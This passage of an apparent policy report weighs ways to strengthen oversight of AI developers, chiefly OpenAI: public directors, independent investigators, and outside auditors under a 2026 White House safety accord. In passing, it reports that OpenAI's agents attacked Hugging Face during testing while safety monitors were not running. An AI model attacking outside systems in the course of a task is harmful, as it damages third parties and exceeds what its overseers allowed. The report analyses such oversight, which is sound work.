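The evidence for compulsory committees is indirect. Industry experts on audit committees seem to reduce misreporting, and OpenAI's committee has twice asked for a model to be delayed. But OpenAI's committee also existed during the two months of warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. A law can require a committee, but its members are directors, so it cannot compensate for poor ones.

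### Directors chosen by government or safety organisations

McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators appoint one or a few directors, or board observers, at AI developers, but they oppose giving government a majority. Another option is to let employees or AI safety organisations choose some directors, much as members of credit unions and cooperatives choose their boards.

The main benefit of a government-appointed director would be information, because a single vote rarely decides anything. If the government added one director to the nine on OpenAI's company board, that person's vote would matter only when the other nine split five to four. A nonvoting observer would learn nearly as much. Microsoft, an investor, had a nonvoting seat at OpenAI after Altman's return and later gave it up, so a representative of the public could probably attend on similar terms.

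Directors normally have to keep a company's secrets, whoever appointed them, so a law would need to specify what a public director may report to the regulator and when. Otherwise, a public director who learned of a dangerous test could not tell the regulator about it.

Government also has its own interests. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that governments in an arms race could become the most dangerous actors, and an official who wanted a powerful military model might push for faster development. Directors chosen by safety organisations would be less exposed to this pressure, but somebody would have to decide which organisations qualify. Some may have taken money from a developer or employ people who hope to work for one.

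The public representatives on the boards of Spain's savings banks seem to have done little to prevent reckless lending. A public director at an AI developer could likewise attend every meeting without changing anything.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein would encourage companies to accept such directors by offering lighter regulation, preference for government contracts, or access to valuable intellectual property. They also describe a stricter option, a federal charter that every AI developer would need and a regulator could revoke. The charter would be far more powerful than a single board seat. Offering lighter regulation seems a poor trade, because the regulator would give up some of its own checks for a director who may be outvoted. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the greatest risk of unusual governance is that it will give regulators a false sense of security.

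A public director could partly make up for a secretive board, because someone outside the company could learn what it was doing. But the director would still need other directors' votes to stop the company, unless the regulator had its own power to intervene.

### Staff and advisers who work for the nonprofit

The SSC's part-time members seem to have no staff of their own. Independent staff could read incident reports, interview researchers and check that safety monitors are running. These staff would report to the committee, and only the Foundation could dismiss them. Directors could then compare the staff's account of a test with the company's.

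Mozilla already does something similar for business strategy. Its president, chief operating officer and chief technology officer work for a management company that Mozilla.org owns, not for the company that makes Firefox. They coordinate Mozilla's organisations and direct its investments rather than inspecting for safety, but they show that a nonprofit owner can have senior technical staff who do not report to the chief executive of its main business.

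Investigators would be a small expense for OpenAI. Ten of them at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million a year, about a quarter of the $40.5 million in grants that the Foundation announced in December 2025. Recruiting them would be harder, because the people best able to find faults in OpenAI's tests could earn more by working for OpenAI, and some might avoid offending a future employer. The Foundation could forbid investigators to join the company for a year or two after leaving. Executives would also have to spend time answering investigators' questions, and more people would know the company's secrets.

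Temporary advisers are a much weaker substitute. In 2025 OpenAI set up a temporary commission on the future of its nonprofit. Its members included Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, and the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, its advice was not binding. The commission recommended a community fund, more transparency, and a clearer separation between OpenAI's mission and its commercial needs. OpenAI created a $50 million fund, but the nonprofit and company boards still share most of their directors. OpenAI seems to have been more willing to provide money than to give up control, and the commission could not object because it had disbanded after making its recommendations.

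No study has tested independent staff at an AI developer. The argument for them rests mainly on what OpenAI's directors have failed to find out, from the release of ChatGPT to the warnings of 2026. Independent investigators might not have spotted those warnings, since OpenAI's own staff misread them. They also could not stop a test or a release on their own authority. But they would make an ordinary board more capable, and a director who ignored their written warning could not easily claim later that nobody had known.

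### Outside auditors and evaluators

An outside auditor checks whether a company's safeguards work as it claims. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to such checks when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page long, and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary.

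Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and gets problems fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the safeguards. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the team and the auditor, and must make sure the company corrects what they find.

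The design reflects the fact that an auditor's finding matters only if someone can act on it. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could do so. If a company's board committee could only make recommendations, executives might accept the easy ones and postpone the rest.

President Trump described the accord's approach as "self-policing", which seems accurate. The accord doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government or prescribe a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will help decide what counts as passing their own audits. If executives also choose and pay the auditor, a firm that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. The board's committee should therefore choose the auditor, decide what the audit covers and receive the full report before executives can edit it.

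The timing of audits also matters. OpenAI had about two months of warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. An auditor who visited once a year on a random date would have had about a one in six chance of arriving during those two months. Visits every three months would have raised the chance to two in three. An auditor might have noticed even earlier that monitors were not running on the tests. But one who examined only finished models would have missed the problem, because the harm happened during testing.

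Audits have drawbacks besides their fees. Evaluators need access to unreleased models and enough time to test them. This may delay a release, and the evaluators may leak secrets or create security risks. Directors can also become overconfident after a favourable report, particularly when specialists disagree about which tests are meaningful. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2023 supported outside audits of governance, but this does not show that audits prevent accidents.

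A state audit law such as Illinois's is attractive mainly because it can make a voluntary promise legally binding, whereas a company can abandon the accord when a competitor catches up. But the value of a compulsory audit depends on how demanding its standards are, who chooses the auditor and who sees the results. If the report goes only to the company, any response still depends on the directors.

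Sending an independent audit report to a regulator would reduce the reliance on directors to act on its findings. *Not for Private Gain* argues that the nonprofit directors' duty to the public is valuable largely because attorneys general can enforce it. The California attorney general's office already meets regularly with OpenAI's executives and some of its directors, and the audit would give it facts to question them about. The office could go to court if the directors ignored a serious finding. However, a court case takes months, and OpenAI may have only days to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so the board and its committee would still make that decision.
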